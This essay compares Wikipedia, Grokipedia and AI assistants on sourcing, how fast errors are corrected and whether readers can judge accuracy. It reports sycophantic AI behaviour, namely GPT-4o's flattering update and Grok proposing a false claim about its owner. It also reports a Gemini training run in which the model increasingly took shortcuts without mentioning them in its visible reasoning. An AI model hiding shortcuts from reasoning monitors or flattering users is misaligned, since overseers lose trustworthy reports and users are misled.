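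Release notes should show when an assistant changes, but they can contain very little detail. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information, and that it had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

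### Can users learn anything from displayed reasoning?

Displayed reasoning is the only one of these disclosures that concerns a single answer. Many models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and a user may spot a wrong assumption or an admitted guess in them. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes how developers used these steps to find where an answer went wrong. Google, which decides how much of this record people can see, then stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning. Users on its developer forum called the change a "massive regression".

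The reasoning can also leave out what matters. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour had improved much more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

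These percentages come from shortcuts on training tasks, so they don't carry over to everyday questions. They do suggest that when displayed reasoning includes an admission of guessing, users have a reason to check the answer. Users learn little from the absence of an admission, because even before the penalty the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned.

### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, on October 27, 2025. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered too liberal. Unlike an assistant's answers, its articles are the same for every reader, so it is a useful test of what an AI-written source is like when one company controls the changes to a shared text.

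For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia's roughly 885,000 original articles within days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. (Triedman also works part-time for a branch of Wikimedia, though not on this study.) They found that 56% of the articles carried a notice saying their text was adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were also copied, including one on an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

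The two encyclopedias differed more in their sources. This comparison uses the source ratings of Wikipedia's editors.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's list favours Wikipedia, because its editors try to follow the list. The list also leaves most sources unrated. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found a similar pattern using separate ratings that combined several outside assessments of news sites. The last row somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources in total.

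They also found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok. One is the source for a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and that conversation began when a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. The sourcing is circular because Grok wrote both the article and the source.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that Grok was more likely to rewrite Wikipedia articles that had many references or that editors had recently fought over. In the political and conspiracy-related articles they examined, the rewritten versions mostly kept the same account of who did what to whom. The tone changed more, with added conflict-oriented or flattering language on some topics.

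*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's biography read as if its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's, but this was true for only about half of the Democrats. The politicians' own views seem to explain the difference better than their party does. Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians sounded further left than Wikipedia's, and those of the most conservative sounded further right. The comparison can't show which encyclopedia is closer to neutral.

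In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalism professor Bill Adair (2026) checked encyclopedia articles about himself, which he was well placed to judge. He counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word biography and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since at Grokipedia's rate 700 words would contain about four errors. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. One man's biography is a tiny sample, and Adair also complained that Wikipedia's version dwelt on trivial events and included no criticism of his work. He thought Grokipedia showed that AI is good at finding details that Wikipedia lacks.

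### When the company keeps the log

Grokipedia readers can only suggest edits, which Grok accepts or rejects. At first, a public feed showed these decisions, and researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center collected them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok was soon making more than three-quarters of the suggestions itself. It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

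A reviewer that makes most of the proposals is a poor substitute for independent editors, even if it often rejects its own proposals. On January 31, 2026, the day after the release of new files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding a sentence to Musk's article saying that the files had never mentioned Musk. The new files mentioned him several times. That doesn't prove wrongdoing, but the proposed sentence was false and concerned the encyclopedia's owner.

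For *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined about 34,500 articles with suggested edits in August 2026. They found no decisions dated after late April and 13,002 suggestions still pending. The text of about 480 other pages was the same in archived copies from before and after the stoppage. The public feed had disappeared months earlier.

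The log had also become unreliable. Grokipedia appears to have rewritten many articles in March. After that, the software could no longer find passages that people had asked it to change, and it relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected. The article on the actress Prunella Scales had 10 approved edits from launch week, and 9 of them now appeared as rejected, although the text seemed to include them. DiResta and Robertson could detect this only because the Tow Center had kept its own copy of the log.

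Grokipedia began accepting edits again around the end of September. Soon afterwards, Mantzarlis reported in Silverman and Mantzarlis's *Briefing* (2026) that 8 of 10 country articles named the wrong head of government. All 10 countries had changed leaders since April, so the result is not an estimate of Grokipedia's usual error rate, but it does show that facts went out of date during the stoppage. People may also encounter those outdated facts in AI systems' answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in such answers, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia.

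### Why Wikipedia restricts AI text

Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, have restricted AI writing. In August 2025 they let administrators quickly delete articles with clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references to nonexistent works or a chatbot's remarks to its user. They banned chatbot-written text in March 2026.

The main argument for the ban is the time it takes to check chatbot-written articles. A chatbot can produce an article with 20 footnotes in a minute. If a volunteer needs 2 minutes to check whether each source supports its sentence, the review takes 40 minutes. Wiki Education's review of AI-flagged articles suggests that skipping these checks would be a mistake.

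The ban also has drawbacks. Wikipedia may miss sound material of the kind Adair found in Grokipedia, and an editor who uses AI carefully has to rewrite good sentences. The ban is also hard to enforce because editors can remove only the text they recognize as AI-written, and they won't recognize all of it. DiResta and Robertson's statement that Wikipedia "blocks AI submissions" is therefore too strong. The ban still allows programs like CLAIRE, which search for contradictions and let a person decide what to change.

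### Does it matter who owns the source?

The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia's servers, but volunteers write the articles and most of the rules. They can also resist the foundation, which paused a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles in June 2025 after editors objected. Users of a commercial assistant can complain or leave, but they have no comparable way to overrule the company. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".

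Volunteer control has its own problems. Few of the contributors who answered the survey on gender were women, and Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia's political articles leaned toward the Democrats. In June 2026 editors banned Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, after he tried to recruit followers to help change its rules on how articles represent different viewpoints, religions and parties. Gustafson defends the ban, saying his methods broke rules meant to keep discussions fair, but adds that the project he proposed was not itself an offence. A sceptic could answer that the editors who benefit from the rules also enforce them. But the discussions are public, so outsiders can read them before deciding who is right.

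Opening a site to suggestions doesn't guarantee a broad group of contributors. On Grokipedia, 13 people made 42.6% of the human requests that DiResta and Robertson counted.

Companies have an advantage over Wikipedia when they find a fault. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update for everyone at once, whereas Wikipedia's editors have to correct a repeated myth article by article and persuade anyone who objects. But this central control also lets a company spread a mistake, or its owner's opinions, just as widely. CJR cites a New York Times analysis that found Musk had changed Grok's responses case by case.

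A company could keep that control and still publish a much better record. It could label each answer with the exact model version and post dated answers to a large fixed set of questions for anyone to compare. Grokipedia's early feed showed that outsiders can audit a source they aren't allowed to edit, but the feed lasted only as long as xAI chose to run it. Wikipedia's administrators can hide old versions too, usually to remove libel or private information, but anyone may download and republish the rest, so the foundation could not quietly withdraw the whole history.

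## How fast are errors corrected, and for whom?

A Wikipedia article's history page records when somebody made a bad edit and when somebody else undid it. Researchers have used these records since 2004 to measure how long damage lasts. Nobody outside the AI companies can do the same for their assistants.

### Who catches a bad edit?

ClueBot NG, a bot that has run on the English Wikipedia since 2010, scores new edits by how much they resemble past vandalism and reverts the highest-scoring ones within seconds. It is good at catching obscenities and gibberish, but it has little evidence for flagging a plausible error, such as a town's founding year changed from 1842 to 1824.

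Volunteers also watch a list of recent changes, which shows every edit to every article. They may spend half a minute on each edit, which is enough to spot a joke but not to look up a town's charter. Editors with the article on their watchlist see the change when they next log in, perhaps a day later, and they are more likely to know the right year. If nobody is watching the page, the mistake stays until a reader notices it and fixes it.

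In a much-cited 2004 study, Fernanda Viégas and colleagues looked at mass deletions, where someone removes all or nearly all of an article, and found that editors reversed half of them within 2.8 minutes. A blank page is about the easiest damage to notice, so we can't infer much from this about how quickly editors fix a wrong date.

*Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) covered all kinds of damage and counted how many times people viewed a damaged article before somebody repaired it. The study counted a version as damaged if a later editor restored an earlier text exactly and either described this as repairing vandalism or used an anti-vandalism tool. To test this method, three judges examined 676 versions that editors had reverted. About 77% of the versions the method flagged were damaged, and it flagged 62% of the damaged ones.

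By this count, editors repaired 42% of 2.1 million incidents of damage within about one view. But 11% lasted more than 100 views, and 0.75% more than 1,000. About 1 in 270 views (0.37%) between September 2002 and October 2006 showed a damaged article.

The true share was probably a little higher. If the method was as accurate for views as for versions, the corrected figure is about 0.46% (0.37% × 0.77 ÷ 0.62). That figure still excludes damage that nobody had repaired by the end of the study.

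Damaged pages were viewed an average of about 90 times per incident, although editors fixed 42% of incidents almost before anyone looked. A few long-lasting cases raise the average. In the worst one, somebody blanked the article "Message" on January 30, 2006, and people opened it about 120,000 times in the 35 hours before it was restored. Editors normally changed this article only once every 19 days. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edit it, so a large audience doesn't guarantee a quick repair.

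The share of page views that showed a damaged article grew exponentially until mid-2006, then dropped as anti-vandalism bots came into wide use. Better evidence of what bots contribute comes from the first half of 2011, when one of them, ClueBot NG, stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a time. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker studied these outages in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013) and found that reverts took almost twice as long while the bot was down. Editors also reverted a smaller share of edits at first, but they got to the rest later.

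### A median of four minutes and a mean of five days

In June 2009 The Signpost published a small study in which a Wikipedia editor searched the histories of 100 randomly chosen articles for the most recent clear case of vandalism in each and timed its repair. The editor found such a case in 25 articles, and 23 of the 25 had been repaired. The table shows how long those repairs took.

| Time to correction | Cases |
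|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 5 |
| 1 minute | 4 |
| 2 minutes | 2 |
| 4 minutes | 1 |
| 5 to 19 minutes | 4 |
| 1 to 12 hours | 4 |
| 1.7 days | 1 |
| 9.8 days | 1 |
| 106 days | 1 |

The median of the 23 values is the twelfth, 4 minutes. The mean is the total, 171,115 minutes, divided by 23, which is 7,440 minutes, or about 5.2 days. One case that lasted 106 days accounts for 89% of the total, and without it the mean would be less than 14 hours.

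The other two cases were still there when the study found them. If we count them as the longest-lasting of all 25, the median rises only to 5 minutes. The mean could rise a lot, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how long those two would have lasted.

The author considered the mean of 5.2 days useless because one more long case could change it completely. That makes it an unreliable estimate, but readers still need to know about the long cases. The median shows how soon somebody will probably fix a particular piece of vandalism. A reader's chance of seeing vandalism depends on how much of it is on the site at any moment, and therefore on the mean. The 16 fastest repairs took 53 minutes altogether. If all 23 articles had the same steady traffic, those 16 cases would have accounted for only about 1 in 3,200 views of vandalized text.

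Twenty-five cases are very few, and readers of The Signpost found two problems with how the author chose them. The study sampled articles rather than edits, so one case from the biography of George W. Bush, which vandals attacked constantly, counted as much as one from a page that had been vandalized once. Editors probably repair busy pages faster, in which case the true median is below 4 minutes. The study also looked only at the latest clear vandalism in each article, which misses older and subtler falsehoods, so it probably understates how many cases last for months.

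### Falsehoods that look true

Priedhorsky and colleagues sorted 308 incidents of damage by type, placing some under more than one. More than half involved nonsense, 28% offensive content and 20% false information. They considered false information the hardest to detect, because most people open an article to learn about a subject they don't know. In one case an editor changed the translation of the Japanese word *uchi* from "inside" to "house". Both translations are correct, but only "inside" made sense in that article.

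Studies based on reverts miss falsehoods that nobody has noticed, so some researchers planted false claims themselves. In 2004 Alexander Halavais, a communication scholar, made 13 false changes to Wikipedia, and editors fixed them all within hours. Magnus suspected that an editor who found one had found the others by looking through the same user's edits, so for *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008) he spread small false claims about philosophers more widely. After 48 hours, editors had removed between a third and a half of them. Magnus then removed the rest, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted.

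Some hoaxes are entire articles about things that don't exist. *Disinformation on the Web*, by Kumar, West and Leskovec, examines 21,218 of these that editors of the English Wikipedia had flagged and deleted. It measures how long detection took from the time a volunteer first reviewed the new article, which was usually within an hour of its creation. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that review, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

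A hoax that survived its first day was much more likely to last. Out of 1,000 hoaxes, about 80 survived that day. Half of those 80 lasted at least another month, and 18% lasted at least another year. The first review removes the crude hoaxes, so those that remain are harder to recognize, and nobody has the job of checking them again.

One long-lived hoax, an article about an invented war called the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" grade for about five years before an editor exposed it in 2012. Hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of only three views a day, but 24 of them were viewed more than 10,000 times each.

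These survival figures are too favourable to Wikipedia because they include only the hoaxes that editors eventually caught. Kumar and colleagues ran a detection program over the site's history and found others that nobody had noticed. The researchers also left out false statements in articles about real people, such as the one about Seigenthaler, because Wikipedia has no label for a single false fact.

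### How far does a correction to an AI answer reach?

Once an editor restores the correct year in a Wikipedia article, every later visitor sees it. If an AI assistant gives the wrong year, most ways of correcting it reach fewer people.

| Correction | Whom it reaches | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A user corrects the assistant in a chat | That conversation, and perhaps the same user's later ones if the assistant saves the correction | Seconds |
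| A user reports the answer to the company | Nobody else, unless the company acts on it | Unknown |
| Somebody corrects the web page behind the answer | People whose questions lead the assistant to search and find the new text | Until the search system rereads the page |
| The company changes the assistant's instructions, adds a filter or restores an earlier model | Everyone who uses that version | Often hours or days after the company decides to act |
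| The company trains a new model | Everyone who switches to it | Usually months |

Suppose one in every 1,000 people who see a wrong year corrects it. On Wikipedia, the mistake would reach 1,000 readers on average before one of them fixed it for everyone. If an assistant gave the same wrong year to 1,000 people, about one of them would correct it, and the correction would apply only to that person's conversation.

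Even the user who made the correction can't be sure that it worked. Models sometimes change their answer just because a user challenges it, so an assistant that now agrees on 1842 might also have agreed on 1850. Correcting the web page helps more people, but the assistant may still answer from what it learned in training.

A company can act quickly when a fault affects many users at once. On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. Complaints spread over the weekend. Late Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

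OpenAI's withdrawal of the update worked like a revert, which requires an earlier version without the fault. If every earlier model also gave the wrong founding year, there would be nothing better to restore. Many people also noticed the flattery within days, whereas an error in one town's founding year might never attract enough complaints for an engineer to look into it. A new model may get the year right but may make mistakes that the old one didn't.

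### A murder that never happened

False statements about private individuals are hard to correct for the same reason, since few people ask about any one individual. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man as the convicted murderer of two of his children. He had killed nobody, but the answer used his full name and included true details about his life. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, the complaint was with Ireland's Data Protection Commission nineteen months later.

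The Norwegian man himself may have been protected from a repeat of the error much sooner. When noyb filed the complaint, it acknowledged that ChatGPT now searched the web for information about people and no longer called him a murderer. But it objected that the false information might still be inside the model, where he could not have it corrected. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Jansen explains that an invented statement's status as personal data depends on whether it appears to be fact or fiction. ChatGPT's answer about the man presented the murders as fact.

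On Wikipedia, any editor who saw such a claim without a source could have deleted it. Somebody still has to see it, but Seigenthaler's friend could find the false biography because everyone saw the same page. A false answer in a private chat may never reach the person it describes, and outsiders can't find out how many people received it.

Companies sometimes block an answer instead of correcting it. In 2023 ChatGPT told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to fix this, but he did not sue, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five such disputes. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error when about to write Hood's name, and Ars Technica traced this to a filter. Such a filter blocks the false claim, but it also blocks true answers about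 Hood and about other people with the same name.

Lawsuits are slow and may not produce a correction. 報新聞 reports that a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist who received a false answer about a radio host had not believed it. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over false accusations of sexual assault in its AI models' answers. Nine months later, a judge in Delaware allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the statements were false or Google was responsible.

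### Do AI summaries take away Wikipedia's repairers?

An AI summary at the top of a search page can repeat a mistake from Wikipedia without sending readers to the article, where they could fix it. If such summaries draw many readers away from Wikipedia, errors may last longer there too.

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan of the University of Washington estimated how many visits Wikipedia has lost this way. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but didn't begin doing so in the European Union until early 2025, so they compared about half a million English articles with their German versions, and did the same with French. Visits from search engines fell by 5.5% more in English than in German, and by 4.8% more than in French. That comes to about 100 million fewer visits to the English edition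 each month.

The effect on people who could see the summaries was probably larger, since only about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States. If Americans made 40% of the search visits and nobody else was affected, their visits would have fallen by about 13%. The real figure may be lower, because Google introduced the summaries in other countries during 2024.

These results assume that traffic to the different language editions would otherwise have followed the same trend. When the researchers tested this assumption, the decline remained statistically significant as long as later departures from that trend were no more than 35 to 40% of the largest one before May 2024, which leaves little room for error. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a drop of 16.5%, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison language. All three comparisons point to a decline, but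 5% is a rough estimate of its size.

Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, made a broader argument a year earlier. She wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" and that more of them were "quality clicks", after which people stayed on the page (Business Today, *Google denies AI Overviews are cutting website traffic in new report*, 2025). Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that Google published no data to support this.

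Even if Reid is right that the total is stable, Wikipedia could have lost visits while other sites gained them. Google also conceded that people who ask for a simple fact, such as the date of the next full moon, may not click on anything, according to heise online's *Google's AI search*. Many people use Wikipedia for such questions. Pew Research Center found that links to Wikipedia were somewhat more common in Google's AI summaries than in its ordinary results, but these links evidently didn't make up for the lost visits.

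Other measurements also show losses, though they aren't directly comparable. Cyber Daily's *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic* (2025) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation counted 8% fewer human visits between March and August 2025 than a year before. The foundation blamed generative AI and social media, but comparing two years can't separate their effects from other causes. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes an experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by about 40% without measurably improving users' ratings of their searches. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that the effect was so much larger partly because that experiment covered publishers in general and recruited fairly active users.

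A 5% loss of readers would have only a small direct effect on repairs, because bots and volunteers who watch recent changes don't depend on search traffic. The loss matters more for neglected articles, where a passing reader may be the only person who could notice a mistake. If it takes 1,000 views on average for somebody to fix an error, the fix takes about ten months in an article with 100 views a month, and about two weeks longer in one with 95. The added delay could be shorter if the lost readers only wanted a quick fact and were unlikely to edit.

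The long-term effect could be larger, because today's regular editors began as readers. Elisabet Carrera, who runs Wikimedia Norway, thinks AI summaries undermine Wikipedia's whole model, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell*. Some evidence suggests that editors care about the size of their audience. After mainland China blocked Wikipedia in October 2005, the economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that contributors outside the mainland, who could still edit the Chinese edition, cut their contributions by about 43% on average. But the block removed a large part of the audience at once, along with many fellow editors, so it is a poor guide to a loss of 5%.

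Direct evidence about AI is weaker. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, who did not measure editing themselves, cite a 2025 study which found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers after its release than other articles did. The study found less certain evidence that editing fell. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), summarizing a Guardian article, reports that editors now also spend time reviewing large amounts of machine-written text. Even if the number of editors stays the same, this leaves them less time to look for wrong dates in old articles.

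## Can readers tell a good article or answer from a bad one?

Until somebody corrects a mistake, readers have to notice it themselves. From an average error rate, they can learn how often a source is wrong, but not which article or answer to doubt. Ana, one of the two imaginary users who each checked 20 of an assistant's 100 answers, did well because she could tell that obscure questions were riskier. Readers without a rule like hers have to judge each article or answer by its text.

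### Judging a Wikipedia article

Chesney (2006), in *An empirical examination of wikipedia's credibility*, asked 258 research staff to read a Wikipedia article and rate its credibility. Some received an article in their own field and others a random one. The experts rated their articles as more credible than the non-experts rated theirs, although both groups had similar opinions of Wikipedia as a whole. The experts also reported mistakes in 13% of the articles.

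This might mean the non-experts were too wary, though the two groups read different articles, and Future of the Book's *getting beyond accuracy in the wikipedia debate* pointed out that academics are naturally more guarded outside their own subject. Only 21% of the staff replied, so the 13% probably represents at most a handful of articles. The experiment also compared average ratings, which can't show whether non-experts would have spotted the articles with mistakes.

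Kumar and colleagues, who measured how long hoaxes last on Wikipedia, tested this more directly. They paired 64 hoaxes that had survived for at least a month with real articles of similar length and formatting. Online workers tried to pick the hoax in each of 320 pairs without searching the web or following links. They were right in 66% of 3,200 judgments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

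People tended to suspect the article that was shorter or had fewer links, although the hoax was often the longer one. The hoaxes that fooled the most people were typically 2.7 times as long as those that fooled the fewest. People also mistook a real article about a Philippine radio station for a hoax 69% of the time. It was very short, had no links and was clumsily written.

A computer program got 86% of the pairs right. It used information from outside the text, such as how often other articles had mentioned the subject and how much the article's creator had edited before. When the researchers limited the program to the article's appearance, it scored 47%, no better than guessing, because they had chosen pairs that looked alike. So the small advantage the workers had over guessing probably came from the content. For example, nearly all the workers recognized "Burger King Stunners" as a hoax.

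### Why a neglected article often looks neglected

Appearance is more useful in ordinary reading, where nobody has paired good articles with similar bad ones. A neglected Wikipedia article is often short, with few links or footnotes and perhaps a years-old "citation needed" tag. An editor who adds a source or tidies a table may also correct a wrong date, so articles that have had more work tend to be neater and more accurate.

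An article's appearance is only loosely connected to its accuracy, since a hoaxer can copy the usual formatting and a beginner can write a true article without it. Kumar and colleagues found that real articles that editors had mistaken for hoaxes had even less formatting than successful hoaxes. Readers also have to notice the signs of a bad article. According to notes on a 2009 conference talk at snurb.info, a study found that American college students ignored Wikipedia's warning tags and didn't seem to know how to look into an article's background.

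An assistant's answers usually lack even this loose connection between good prose and accuracy, because the model describes an obscure town as smoothly as Paris, whether or not its training text contained the facts. Good prose used to be weak evidence of care because it took time to write, but an assistant can write it in seconds. An editor who pastes AI text into a neglected Wikipedia article makes that article harder to judge.

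Fluent writing can also mislead readers about how much they have understood. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that it is hard for readers to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one.

### Does the model's own confidence help?

A model's internal probabilities vary, even though its text may look equally certain throughout. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether those probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, and whether readers can do the same from the text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

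In the first part of the study, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. We can score Ana and Ben the same way if we count accepting an answer as high confidence, checking it as low confidence, and a tie as half. Ana scores 0.83, and Ben, who checks every fifth answer regardless of topic, scores 0.50.

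| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The people were therefore much closer to Ben than to Ana. The models' probabilities contained useful information that was missing from the explanations. Participants who thought they knew a topic well were no better at judging the answers. On the same scale, the workers who looked for hoaxes scored 0.66.

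Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Developers tune models to give answers that people prefer, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Once a model has produced an answer, it may also generate whatever text best fits that answer, which makes the answer sound certain.

People also overestimated how accurate the models were. The study probably exaggerates this, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50 to 63% of the questions right, and participants had no way of knowing that the questions were so hard. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

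In the second part, another 179 people read explanations that differed in length and began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54, compared with 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of confidence). The opening phrase strongly affected their confidence. People were better at telling right from wrong among the ratings where that phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence.

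But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across both parts, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps someone who can check it, and participants had only the model's response and their own knowledge.

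These models were already old in January 2025, when UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in Nature Machine Intelligence, so the figures may not hold for current assistants. Most chatbots don't show users these probabilities. A user can ask an assistant how sure it is, but earlier research cited by Steyvers and colleagues found such statements less accurate than the internal probabilities.

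### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A user may trust an assistant more and still be no better at deciding which answers to accept. Kim and colleagues measured acceptance directly by giving 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with an answer from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web. The last column of the table is the average of the share of right answers participants accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected.

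| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as calibrated reliance requires. People accepted many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong.

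The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. They would have scored 90% by accepting every answer, so with an assistant this good, rejecting right answers would have caused more errors than accepting wrong ones.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Contradictions are a useful warning, but most people either missed them or accepted the answer anyway. The difference is uncertain because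 it rests on only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

Explanations can help when readers can check the reasoning themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People given explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and overruled more of its wrong ones than people given other kinds of support. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find a bad step in the argument, but careful reading alone won't reveal a wrong population figure. In the same paper's experiment with visual puzzles, adding an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate.

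### Confidence labels in a chatbot

Developers could also display a confidence rating beside each answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had a confidence label or percentage, some had source icons, some had sources plus cautious or confident wording, and some had none of these.

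On a 5-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and that of wrong ones at 3.63. Those who saw a confidence rating gave high-confidence answers an average of 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. The confidence rating therefore affected people's judgment about as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither affected it much.

The researchers showed high and low confidence ratings equally with right and wrong answers, so the ratings could not have helped anyone tell which answers were right. The experiment shows how people respond to a confidence rating, but not how well an accurate one would work. The researchers also didn't ask people to accept or reject the answer. Someone who rates a drug dose 3.6 out of 5 for accuracy might still check it before taking the drug.

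An accurate rating could still mislead people who misunderstand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it.

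Many users think they can judge answers without such help. In the researchers' survey of 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, 79% were at least moderately confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy. But right and badly wrong answers received only slightly different ratings, which suggests that many of these users were overconfident.

After participants learned whether the answer was right, the labels and sources no longer measurably affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence rating, trust fell by an average of 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by about half a point if it was right.

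### Does experience make people better calibrated?

People who use an assistant every day might learn when to doubt it, but only if they find out which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually an AI. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth showed how much that record affected people's reliance on the adviser.

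When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the accurate adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference. People generally relied heavily on the AI at first and became more cautious only after seeing it make mistakes. In an experiment that compared AI and human advisers, people followed the AI more often (83% against 65%).

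The AI was instructed to argue for wrong answers, and an assistant that is always wrong is much worse than anything people normally use. Five conversations are also too few to show what happens over months. But if people without feedback can't detect an adviser that is always wrong, they will probably find it even harder to detect one that is wrong one time in ten.

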